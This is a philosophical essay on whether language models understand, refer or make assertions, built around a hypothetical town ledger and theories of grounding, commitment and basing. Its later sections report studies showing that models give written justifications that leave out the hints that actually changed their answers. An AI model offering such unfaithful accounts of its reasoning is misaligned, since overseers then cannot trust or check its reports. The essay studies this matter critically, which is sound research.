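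The historical chain explains how someone can refer to things she has never met, but only if she is already a speaker. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others did, or the name loses its reference. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. A guidebook is about Paris only because people use it that way, but a student who reads it and then talks about Paris is herself referring to the city. This returns us to the question of whether a language model is more like the student or the book.

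### Inherited grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, class the model with the book. They accept that its training text is full of grounded words but deny that the model inherits this grounding. They draw two routes from a person's question to propositions about the world. On the human route, she consults and interprets texts, and she also has a separate connection to the world through experience. On the other route, she prompts the model and interprets its output. In their diagram, the model has no arrow of its own to the world, and the person turns its strings into propositions.

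They also define success. For a person in situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the propositions that a well-placed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) those that a reader would take from the model's output. The model is sound on *h* when

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that its output contains nothing the texts do not support. If the texts are wrong, a sound answer is false. On this account, what the model achieves when all goes well is a kind of coherence with what people have written, and any truth in it is due to the people.

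Floridi and colleagues' position is hardest to defend where a machine has sensors. They treat the output of cameras, robots and software tools as more content of the same general kind as text. They discuss a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues, which found that language and vision-language models learn to give a word a higher probability when the matching thing appears in a scene or caption, and that the increase is larger than word statistics predict. Disabling some of the components that carry this information weakened the effect. Floridi and colleagues reply that pixels are representations too, so the model has learned a pattern between two sets of representations. But signals from a retina also represent what is in front of the eye. If processing representations rules out contact with the world, it rules out human contact with the world too. They add that human beings have experience,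 which may be the real difference, but they do not explain why *reference* should need it.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives a better reason to doubt that sensors are enough. Every use of the word "gold" has countless causes, including jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as the metal, and none of them stands out by itself as what the word refers to. Müller argues that the word refers to the metal because speakers want to refer to it. A computer that manipulates meaningless symbols has no wants or intentions, so it can't get its first meanings that way. If its symbols already mean something, they can't have got their meaning from its computing. He concludes that anyone who thinks the mind is a computer must also think that it has some meanings built in from the start.

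### A gauge for the ledger

Suppose an engineer runs a cable from the river gauge to the ledger. A float rises with the water and turns a wheel, which changes a voltage, and every ten minutes the ledger receives a number. When the number is above four, a rule enters claim 1, "The river is above four metres," which the operator used to type. The various positions imply roughly the following about this change.

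| Position | What the gauge changes |
|---|---|
| Davidson | An observer can now see what prompts claim 1, but one cable and no history with other speakers is too little for meaning. |
| Putnam | Claim 1 has an entry move. The ledger still has no exit moves, and "bus" is as unconnected as before. |
| Harnad | Not much, since the engineer, not the ledger, decided which signals count as "above four metres". |
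| Bender and Koller | The ledger now receives something besides linguistic form, so their argument no longer covers claim 1. |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The role of claim 1 has one more connection. Whatever meaning its role gave it before, it still has. |
| Rapaport | The reading is a new mark inside the ledger, and its link to the sentence is the kind of link that he counts as semantic. |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Any reference that "river" has borrowed from the operator stays in place, and the cable adds a second route to the river. |
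| Cappelen and Dever | The ledger has a new source of evidence. If it could already talk about the river, it did not need one for that. |
| Floridi and colleagues | The ledger has more content to consult, and people still supply the interpretation. |
| Müller | There is a new causal chain, but nothing in the ledger selects the river from among its links. |

If the gauge is to fix what "river level" refers to, Müller's point needs an answer. The voltage causes the entry as surely as the river does, so claim 1 could just as well be about the voltage. One answer is that the engineer installed the gauge to measure the river, but this makes the ledger's reference depend on her purposes. A second gauge of a different kind would do better. If a pressure sensor on the river bed also feeds the ledger, and the ledger enters claim 1 only when both readings are high, then the voltage in the first cable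 is no longer a good candidate, because it doesn't account for the second reading. The level of the river accounts for both, but so does heavy rain in the hills, and excluding that would take further sensors or Davidson's other speakers. Still, causes can narrow the candidates without anyone in the system wanting to refer to anything. It seems reasonable to allow that enough causes could fix the reference of "river level", and that the permutation which makes claim 1 about the bridge would then be wrong.

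That would improve the ledger, but it would fall far short of understanding. Something can respond reliably to the world without any grasp of it, as Brandom's landmines do. Kripke's account leads to a similar conclusion. A speaker can refer to Plato while knowing almost nothing about him, so her referring to him shows little about what she grasps.

A defender of the sufficiency claim could amend it to say that coherence gives a claim its role, contact gives it its reference, and an agent with both understands the claim. This is much more plausible, though it concedes that coherence alone is not enough. But the ledger with its gauges now has some role and some reference for claim 1, and it is hard to believe that the ledger needed only the engineer's cable to understand that claim.

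Suppose weeds hold the float up after the water has fallen. The operator looks out of the window, sees that the towpath is dry and says that the gauge must be stuck. She can say this because she takes the reading as a sign of the river's level, which doesn't depend on the reading. The ledger can flag a disagreement between the float and the pressure sensor only if the engineer has stored a rule that they should agree, and even then it has only a conflict between two entries. To treat one of them as a mistake about the river, it would have to treat the river's actual level as what makes its entries right or wrong, and so far only the operator and the engineer do that.

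## Who holds an agent to its commitments

When the operator says that the gauge must be stuck, she treats its reading as something that can be wrong. She would treat a colleague's report the same way, but she could also ask him to retract it. It is less clear that she could ask the ledger to do this. So far the ledger's entries have counted as commitments, but storing a sentence does not make a thing answerable for it. If a court transcript records a witness's false statement that a bridge was closed, the witness is answerable for the statement, not the transcript.

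The witness has a commitment because other people treat her as having one. In Geurts's (2023) examples, if I promise to mow your lawn, I become committed to mowing it, and if I tell you that I have mowed it, I become committed to the truth of what I said. Commitments like these are statuses that people create by treating each other as having them. Brandom's theory of meaning starts from these statuses, so anyone who uses it to defend the sufficiency claim has to show that a program can have them.

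### Keeping score

Brandom, adapting an idea of David Lewis's, describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed to and entitled to. An assertion adds to the speaker's commitments and lets the others draw consequences from it and ask for reasons. Scorekeepers also distinguish the commitments a speaker acknowledges from the others that follow from his words. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) gives the example of someone who says "I only claimed the app helps with loneliness", but whose other remarks commit him to playing down the app's risks.

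Suppose the designer gives the ledger a second list, for the claims of whoever is talking to it. The ledger holds claims 1 to 3 and the rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge. A bus driver comes to the terminal and asks about the bridge.

| Move | The ledger's score | The driver's score |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger answers that the bridge is closed. | Committed to claim 3, and entitled to it until someone objects. | Nothing yet. |
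| The driver says that he crossed it ten minutes ago. | Still committed to claim 3, but now owes a reason. | Committed to having crossed, and so to the bridge's having been open. Entitled, because he was there. |
| The ledger cites claims 1 and 2. | Now openly committed to 1 and 2 as well. | Unchanged, but he owes a reply. |
| The driver says that engineers raised the bridge last week, and that it now stays open until the river reaches six metres. | No longer entitled to 2, or to 3, which rests on it. Still committed to both. | Committed to this claim too. Entitled, because he has read the engineers' notice. |
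| The ledger withdraws 2 and 3. | Committed to claim 1 only. | Unchanged. |

At the fourth move, the ledger is committed to two claims it is not entitled to. On Brandom's account, it ought to defend or withdraw them. Without this obligation, the score would be only a list of sentences.

Scorekeepers with different beliefs may keep different scores for the same speaker, because they draw different consequences from the same claim. A driver who knows that the school bus uses the bridge may take the ledger's first answer to commit it to the claim that the pupils will be late, although the ledger has no entry about pupils. Brandom calls a report of a speaker's commitments *de dicto* if it gives what the speaker would acknowledge, and *de re* if it draws on the scorekeeper's own beliefs.

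The ledger now has a list for each speaker, but the second list raises the same question as the first. It records what the driver said. It becomes a score only if the driver is held answerable for those sentences, and nothing in the table requires that.

### Being right and seeming right

Perhaps the "ought" could come from the ledger's own rules instead of from other people. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a difficulty for this idea in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1982. Imagine a woman who has done many sums, but none with numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

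- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose someone asks an agent for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that matches addition for every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one, so she should have said 5. She may remember telling herself to count out two heaps and then count them together, but her past use of "count" is also finite and fits more than one rule.

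Brandom concludes from such cases that following a rule can't always mean consulting a statement of it, because one would need a second rule for applying the statement, and a third for applying the second. He also concludes that it can't mean only behaving regularly, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many different regularities, and a rule has to be something one can break.

Suppose the river has stayed below five metres ever since the engineer connected the gauge. The ledger's behaviour so far fits both "enter claim 1 when the reading is above four" and "enter claim 1 when the reading is between four and five." One night the reading is 5.3 and the ledger enters nothing. The engineer calls this a fault because she wanted the first rule. She can't settle the matter by reading the program, because a printed program needs interpreting. The machine's behaviour can't settle it either,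 because that behaviour includes what we call breaking down. Kripke pointed out that we count something as a breakdown only by reference to what the designer intended.

The difficulty is worse for an agent that is the only judge of its own correctness. Wittgenstein argued that if whatever seems right to such an agent *is* right, there is no point in talking about being right. He compared one kind of private check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. A ledger that checks an entry against its own justification record may be doing much the same thing.

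Freeman's internal normativity, under which a system maintains its own standards and may revise them with a justification, raises this problem. Suppose the ledger has the rule "Trust the float unless the pressure sensor disagrees." One evening the sensor disagrees and the ledger enters claim 1 anyway. When it checks its work and finds the breach, it could withdraw the entry or amend the rule to read "unless the pressure sensor disagrees before dark." If its standard for amendments is that they should remove conflicts with as little disruption as possible, the second option may well meet it. An agent that always amended its rules this way would never count as having made a mistake, because it would turn every breach into an exception. A stricter standard for amendments would prevent this, but the ledger maintains that standard too and may revise it.

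Self-correction is still possible. As long as a rule stays fixed, the ledger can detect its own breaches, and people also revise their own standards with good reason. But the ledger cannot distinguish improving a rule from excusing a breach of it. Someone who has given up sugar and decides on the second day that honey doesn't count may think she has clarified her resolution, but a friend can tell her that she has broken it.

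### A status that others confer

Brandom holds that the friend's part is essential. In a passage Muhammad points to, Brandom denies that any pattern of moves by a single individual could give its states the relevant kind of inferential content. To have such content, the individual must take part in a practice where others can attribute commitments to it and it can accept or dispute them.

If commitment is a social status, coherence inside one agent cannot create it. Imagine two ledgers with the same entries, rules and records. One runs in the town office, where drivers challenge its answers and the council corrects it when the drivers are right. The other runs in a locked cellar, where no one challenges or corrects it. They are equally coherent, but only the one in the office could have commitments. On this view, when P2 describes an agent that "keeps its commitments coherent", it presupposes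 a status that no internal arrangement can create.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this reasoning to language models. Undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of losing your entitlements. Because such a position is not an ability, no test of a model's abilities could show that the model has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems one.

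They might do so easily, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive understanding from the status. A company can make promises, break them and retract its public statements, but few people think it understands anything beyond what its staff understand. If the town passed a bylaw that made the ledger answerable for its entries, the ledger would acquire a status without any change in how it works. Brandom could reply that a real participant must also keep score on others and respond to their challenges with some grasp of what is at issue. That is reasonable, but we would still need to explain what such a grasp consists in.

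### Doubts about the social account

A single agent's past behaviour is finite and fits more than one rule. The same is true of a community's, so appealing to the community may not solve the problem. If everyone in town misapplies "closed" in the same way, nobody is left to correct them.

Brandom answers that correctness is not whatever the community agrees on. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker takes to be true from what she herself takes to be true, and she may find everyone else mistaken. The driver did this when he took the ledger to be committed to the bridge being closed but held that the bridge was open. This explains well how people in a conversation can distinguish being right from seeming right, but it seems to require only two perspectives, which one person can occupy at different times. The operator can read yesterday's notes and see that she was wrong. Kripke himself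 allowed that we may describe Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, although he thought we would then be applying our own community's standards to him.

A designer might imitate the operator by splitting the ledger into two programs that check each other. Checking one against the other would be no better than comparing two copies of the same newspaper unless the programs could go wrong independently, and something would still have to show which was right when they disagreed. So the claim that a solitary agent can have no commitments looks too strong. The rule-following argument does support the weaker claim that an agent's judgements must be open to correction by something other than those same judgements.

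A second worry is that the account may be circular. To keep score, the driver must take the ledger to have said that the bridge is closed. This attitude is about the ledger and has content, so he already has intentionality. If we explain intentionality by commitments, and commitments by attitudes like his, our explanation presupposes intentionality. Brandom tries to avoid this by starting from attitudes that people show in what they do. In one of his examples, people may enter a hut only if they show a certain kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. They can do this without having the thought "she is not entitled to enter". But the beatings, too, form a finite pattern that fits more than one rule about leaves. Brandom accepts this and does not claim to explain norms in non-normative terms.

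That leaves his theory dependent on how well we understand the norms it starts with. Gideon Rosen asked whether we grasp normativity any better than we grasp meaning. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, pursues the question by asking what kind of norm a commitment is, and finds no clear answer. Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. But people are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, whereas someone who guesses is committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Brandom also suggests that one can define commitment by entitlement. If C(A) means that someone is committed to doing A, and E(A) that she is entitled to do it, the definition is

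C(A) = not E(not A).

Suppose an ambulance driver has promised one patient that she will cross the bridge today and another that she won't. By this definition, each promise removes her entitlement to do what the other requires, so she is entitled neither to cross nor to stay. Yet Brandom allows that a person with conflicting commitments may still be entitled to one of them.

Laurier also doubts that relations between commitments involve any "ought". Someone who is committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. She can't lack the second commitment, so she can't be irrational for lacking it, though she would be irrational if she refused to acknowledge it. Laurier therefore suggests that the norms apply to acknowledgements, which are acts, and not to the commitments themselves. These acts are intentional, so a theory of intentionality that starts from them leaves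 their own intentionality unexplained.

Laurier offers this as a clarification, not a refutation. But if the norms apply to acts of acknowledgement, what an agent does matters more than the status others give it, which makes a purely social account less plausible. This supports the case for the ledger only if displaying a sentence on a screen can be an act of acknowledging it.

### Having something to lose

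Perhaps the ledger displays a sentence without acknowledging it because nothing is at stake for the ledger. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn." He thought that understanding even an ordinary story requires a sense of what matters to the people in it, which a reader can have only if some things matter to him. Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do reckoning and contrasts it with judgment, which requires an agent to care about the difference between the world and its own representation of it, and to take responsibility for getting the world right. The operator exercised judgment in this sense when she looked out at the dry towpath and stopped believing the gauge.

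Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss a more exact version by Butlin and Viebahn, who hold that only an agent that others can sanction is able to assert. Sanctioning has three conditions: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two, since developers train them on human ratings of their answers. They support the third with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The thermometer meets the first two conditions, but it seems absurd to say that anyone has sanctioned it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

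A critic can reply that this confuses caring with understanding. A clerk on her last day at work may not mind whether people believe her, yet she understands the road closures she reads out. Haugeland could answer that she cared about such things when she learned to speak, and that a creature to which nothing had ever mattered could not have learned. This may well be true of human beings, but to extend it to every possible speaker, he would need to show that there is no other way to learn. Caring is more convincing as a condition for being held to a claim, since there is no point in reproaching something to which nothing matters, such as a thermometer.

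### Whether chatbots assert anything

Chatbots do much of what P2 requires. Williams and Bayne note that people expect someone who asserts a thing to defend it, explain it, avoid immediately contradicting it, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported, and that advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree. They treat this as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, but not as proof that chatbots make assertions. They also present four objections: that chatbots lack understanding, lack beliefs and intentions, can't track what their listeners think, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

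One compromise is that chatbots speak on behalf of someone else, like an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that nobody plays the father's role in a typical chatbot conversation. A second compromise treats the conversation as make-believe, but this treats chatbots no differently from pocket calculators. Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is not yet asserting in the full sense, but she has partly developed some of the abilities that assertion requires. Williams and Bayne think that something similar is true of chatbots, though with a different mixture of abilities.

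In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) also rejects the idea that chatbots speak for someone else, and finds that responsibility for a chatbot's output seems to belong to the chatbot itself. This leaves a choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening our notion of responsibility. Treating assertion as a matter of degree does not remove that choice. A toddler's parents answer for what she says until she can do so herself, but it is unclear who would answer for a chatbot.

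The argument about norms depends partly on where a machine could get them. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that conventions of correct and incorrect use give words their meaning. Floridi and colleagues hold that language models rely on grounding that people have already done, but Gubelmann denies that words need such grounding. In his version of the octopus story, the octopus also listens to two experts on fending off bears, and learns from conversation alone to give sound advice. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), his position is that a community's norms leave traces in the text its members write, and a model can in principle learn the norms from those traces.

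Learning what a norm requires is different from being bound by it. An anthropologist may know exactly when the hut-dwellers demand a leaf without owing anyone a leaf herself. Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them, and says flatly that machines cannot commit. Gubelmann would at least partly agree. Williams and Bayne cite him among those who argue that current models lack intentions and interests of their own, and therefore do not perform speech acts.

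Sambrotta (2026) takes a stricter view in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*. The article he discusses argues that language models remain outside the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and that training cannot bring them into it. Adults who correct a child treat her as having undertaken a commitment, whereas training adjusts a model to statistical norms about which words occur together. Sambrotta agrees, and he rejects the idea that models make proto-assertions, because he thinks they lack even a partial grasp of inferential norms. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although no agent has undertaken the commitments.

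The contrast with children is less secure than Sambrotta suggests. People who rate a model's answers during training often mark them as right or wrong, as a parent might. If the difference is that the parent holds the child answerable, it lies in the corrector's attitude, and people could change their attitude to machines. The rule-following argument also weakens the claim that models follow statistical norms instead of inferential ones. If a finite record of behaviour fits many rules, it fits rules of both kinds, so the record alone can't show that a model follows only statistical ones. Sambrotta can still point to the training objective, but the fact that engineers optimised a model to predict words doesn't by itself show what the model had to learn to predict them.

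### One answer from Claude

Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to an actual conversation. In November 2025 Claude Sonnet (Muhammad does not say which version) answered the question "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" in a short passage in which Muhammad found four commitments:

1. Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
2. AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and help isolated people.
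3. They also carry risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy.
4. Governments should therefore regulate them, not ban them.

Muhammad then intervened twice, first by asking Claude to reconsider in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy." Claude accepted the terms and said that they strengthened the case for regulation. It still opposed a ban, pointing out that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Claude's first commitment assumed that users choose freely. Muhammad objects that lonely users are not choosing freely if companies manipulate them, and that Claude left the commitment unchanged.

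The second prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described and make prohibition "more defensible." But it discussed only what would follow if the data showed such harm, and never said its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude remained coherent and described very well what a revision would involve, but did not clearly make one.

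The test is very small, with one conversation, two interventions and one reader who decided what each answer committed Claude to. Muhammad admits that it is narrow and that many people would hedge in the same way. Claude may also have had no obligation to withdraw anything. A drink can give genuine comfort to someone whose health it is ruining, so the second commitment may be consistent with the studies, even though Claude conceded a contradiction. A speaker who hears of unnamed studies from a stranger also has good reason to say "if that is so." If Claude had given up its claim at once, a critic could have objected that it would give up any claim.

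Muhammad replies to the comparison with people that they belong to a practice in which others can later hold them to what they said, whereas nothing binds Claude to its earlier answers. If that is the difference, three answers could not have shown it, however Claude had worded them. A longer test could at least show whether a revision lasts. The tester would give a model a good reason to withdraw a claim and then, many questions later, set it a problem that the claim would make easy to solve. If the model used the claim again, the tester could remind it that it had withdrawn the claim, as people do when they hold one another to their word.

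## Whether a recorded justification is the reason for the assertion

When people hold a speaker to her word, they ask for her reasons, and they usually want the ones that led her to make the claim. The ledger can produce a justification record for claim 3 whenever the operator asks. But someone can have a good reason for a claim, and cite it sincerely, without making the claim because of it.

A shop manager believes that her new assistant is stealing from the till, and she has watched security footage that shows him doing it. But she made up her mind on his first day because she despises people from his part of town, and if the footage had shown nothing, she would have decided that he knew where the camera was. She has good evidence and will show it to the police, but she believes he is stealing because she is prejudiced. A colleague who trusted the assistant until he saw the footage has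 the same belief and evidence, but he believes it because of the footage.

The basing relation is what philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The colleague bases his belief on the film, but the manager doesn't base hers on it. She still understands the sentence "he is stealing from the till", so basing an assertion badly doesn't show that the speaker fails to understand it. Basing matters to the argument for sufficiency because, according to P1, understanding is partly an ability to justify, and, according to P2, the ledger has that ability because of its records. If the records made no difference to what the ledger asserted, it could justify its claims only in the way a press officer can justify a decision that the minister made for other reasons.

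### Being moved by a reason and seeing that it is one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers most often explain basing by causation. On this view, someone bases a belief on a reason if the reason produced or sustains the belief in the right way. The film neither produced nor sustained the manager's belief. The
 words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like one from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, and the belief that he sees her rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. The first belief helped to cause the second, but it isn't his evidence for it. Kevin McCain excludes such cases by counting only direct causes, roughly those that would still make a difference to the belief if everything else stayed the same. If the man's pain stayed the same, he would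 believe that his leg hurts whether or not he thought he saw Sylvia.

Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer raises the opposite problem. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he also committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts his cards completely and concludes from them that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves this. He sees that the argument proves it, but the crimes are so horrible, and he so badly wants the killer of all eight to have been found, that the argument could not convince him without the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, arguing that a man who believes something solely because of cards doesn't know it.

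Whoever is right, the lawyer sees that a reason supports his belief, but that reason doesn't cause him to hold it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye argues that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that it supports the belief. A machine might meet the first requirement but not the second, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

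### Two ledgers with the same record

Suppose the town tries two designs. The first works like Doyle's truth maintenance system and keeps claim 3 only while a working justification supports it. When the operator withdraws claim 1, the program checks the record and retracts claim 3. The record is operative because it helps determine what the ledger asserts.

In the second design, a language model receives the operator's question, claims 1 and 2, and the day's messages. It answers that the bridge is closed. In response to a further request, it then writes a justification, which the program stores beside the answer. The stored text may exactly match the first ledger's record, "1, 2, modus ponens". But the model may have answered this way because one of the messages mentioned a flood, and bridges in stories about floods are usually closed.

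Better records would not remove the doubt about whether a recorded justification is the reason for an assertion. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reconstructs what an agent did from the log of its actions and observations. The resulting report must cite a supporting log entry for each requirement it lists as satisfied. In the evaluations, these reports were more faithful to the log than reports that a language model wrote without such constraints. But the method writes its report after the agent has acted, and a log entry can show that the agent had the evidence when it acted without showing that it acted because of that evidence.

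Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, mentions an account on which someone bases a belief on a reason if she is disposed to revise the belief or give it up when she loses the reason. This suggests a more direct test, which is to remove the cited premise and see whether the assertion changes. The first ledger passes because removing claim 1 also removes claim 3. To test the second, one would delete claim 1 from everything the model reads, not only from the stored justification, and then ask about the bridge again. If the model still answers that the bridge is closed, claim 1 probably did not produce the original answer.

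"Probably" is needed because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason. If a road crew has also reported that the bridge is closed, claim 3 will stay in the first ledger after claim 1 is removed, even though claim 1 was one of the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. McCain's account therefore includes a second check, which is to keep the cited reasons, remove every other direct cause, and see whether the belief remains.

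A test can also wrongly suggest that a language model relies on a premise, because deleting the sentence may confuse the model enough to change its answer. Replacing the premise is safer if the replacement implies a particular new answer. If claim 2 becomes "If the river is above four metres, only buses may cross", a model that relies on it should answer that only buses may cross.

### Experiments on written reasoning

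Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Because this reasoning comes first, it could help produce the answer, unlike a justification that the model adds later. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer. In the first, the question shapes the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In the second, the question leads directly to the answer, and the written reasoning contributes nothing, though it may be plausible and even correct.

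In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models can give a justification that isn't the reason for their answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice problems from the BIG-Bench Hard set and added features that favoured one answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". The models tended to follow the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern, and the models instead argued for the answer they had reached.

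In a 2025 Anthropic study, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hints to questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

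Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A designer who stores only the explanation in the final answer may therefore be storing the less complete account. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

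Like the manager's prejudice, an unmentioned hint in these experiments influenced the outcome but does not appear among the stated reasons. (Hints can also be good reasons, such as when they come from an expert.) But the experiments don't show that the reasons a model does state have no effect on its answer. A student may glimpse her neighbour's answer and still work through the problem, and both may affect what she writes. To find out whether the stated reasons affect the answer, one has to change them and see whether the answer changes.

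Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. They gave each model invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", using made-up words so that the answers could not come from its training. Each question required a chain of two to six look-ups, and the model had to write down every step.

1. The experimenters changed one fact and ran the model again, so that it wrote a different result at one step.
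2. They copied the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, from the place where it wrote that step.
3. They put these activations into the original run at the corresponding place and let the model finish.
4. They checked whether the final answer changed to the one that the altered step implied.

Putting the activations into the written steps changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when the same activations were put in a random place. Altering the underlying fact in the prompt in the same way changed the answer as predicted in 83% of cases, so the effect of the written steps was close to the largest the method could have shown. In Qwen3-1.7B, the rate for the written steps was 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, so the smaller model's steps became less like reasons as the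 problems got harder.

The experimenters also tried the simpler method of editing the written step and letting the model continue. This changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Across the same items, 111 changed only under the text edit and 14 only under the internal one. One explanation is that a model may go along with an altered step even if its answer didn't depend on the original step. So the simpler version of the premise test may overstate how far a model relies on its stated reasons.

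The result concerns easy look-ups and two models from one family, but it agrees with *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026). That paper replaced a navigation model's written reasoning while leaving its camera images and instructions unchanged. The model performed worse, even when the replacement described the scene correctly and differed only in the direction it recommended.

Other experiments found less dependence on particular steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering or deleting a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, and suggested that models can recover the answer from the remaining steps. If so, a step may support the answer even though removing it changes nothing. But a step can also make no difference because the model had already settled on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026)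 cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often go on writing long after that point.

The justification recorded in the second ledger may or may not be the reason for the assertion, and only tests of the particular model on the particular kind of question could show which. A designer who wants to be sure could have the model translate the question into a formal program and let the program compute the answer, as Lyu and colleagues did in a system that Young describes. The answer then necessarily comes from the recorded derivation, although the model may still mistranslate the question.

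### Carroll's regress

An operative record affects what the ledger asserts, but the assertion may still not be based on that record. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, imagines a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first, because he doesn't think his having fun is evidence of suffering.

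If the missing element is that the thinker sees the premises as supporting the conclusion, a designer might try adding this to the record. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why that would not help. In his dialogue *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- B: These two sides of the triangle are each equal to a third thing.
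- Z: These two sides of the triangle are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him by logic to accept Z.

1. Achilles asks him to accept C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds C to the premises.
2. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He points out that someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z must be true if they are.
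3. Achilles therefore asks him to accept D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise agrees again, and Achilles writes it down.
4. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs E, which says that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are.

Months later, Achilles is still adding premises to his notebook. He has more than a thousand but is no closer to Z, because someone would still have to infer Z from them, however many he adds.

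The same would happen to a ledger that could store sentences but had no procedure for modus ponens. If it held claims 1 and 2, adding "If 1 and 2 are true, 3 is true" would give it a third sentence but not claim 3. The actual ledger reaches claim 3 because its program performs an operation when it finds two entries of the right form. The words "modus ponens" in the record only name that operation. A designer could add a page explaining why claims 1 and 2 support claim 3, but this would lengthen the record without bringing the ledger any closer to seeing that they do. Peter Winch concluded that learning to infer is learning to do something, and not only learning which sentences follow from which.

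### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian calls his requirement the Taking Condition. To infer, a thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. The condition explains what the depressive lacks and why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but an ordinary person can't see that without the proof. A program, by contrast, could easily have a rule that goes from the axioms to the theorem in one step.

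The taking condition may restart Carroll's regress. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, the thinker must arrive at that belief somehow. If she infers it from a general principle, that inference requires its own taking. She must also use the belief, and moving from "these premises support this conclusion" to the conclusion looks like another inference, which would require another taking.

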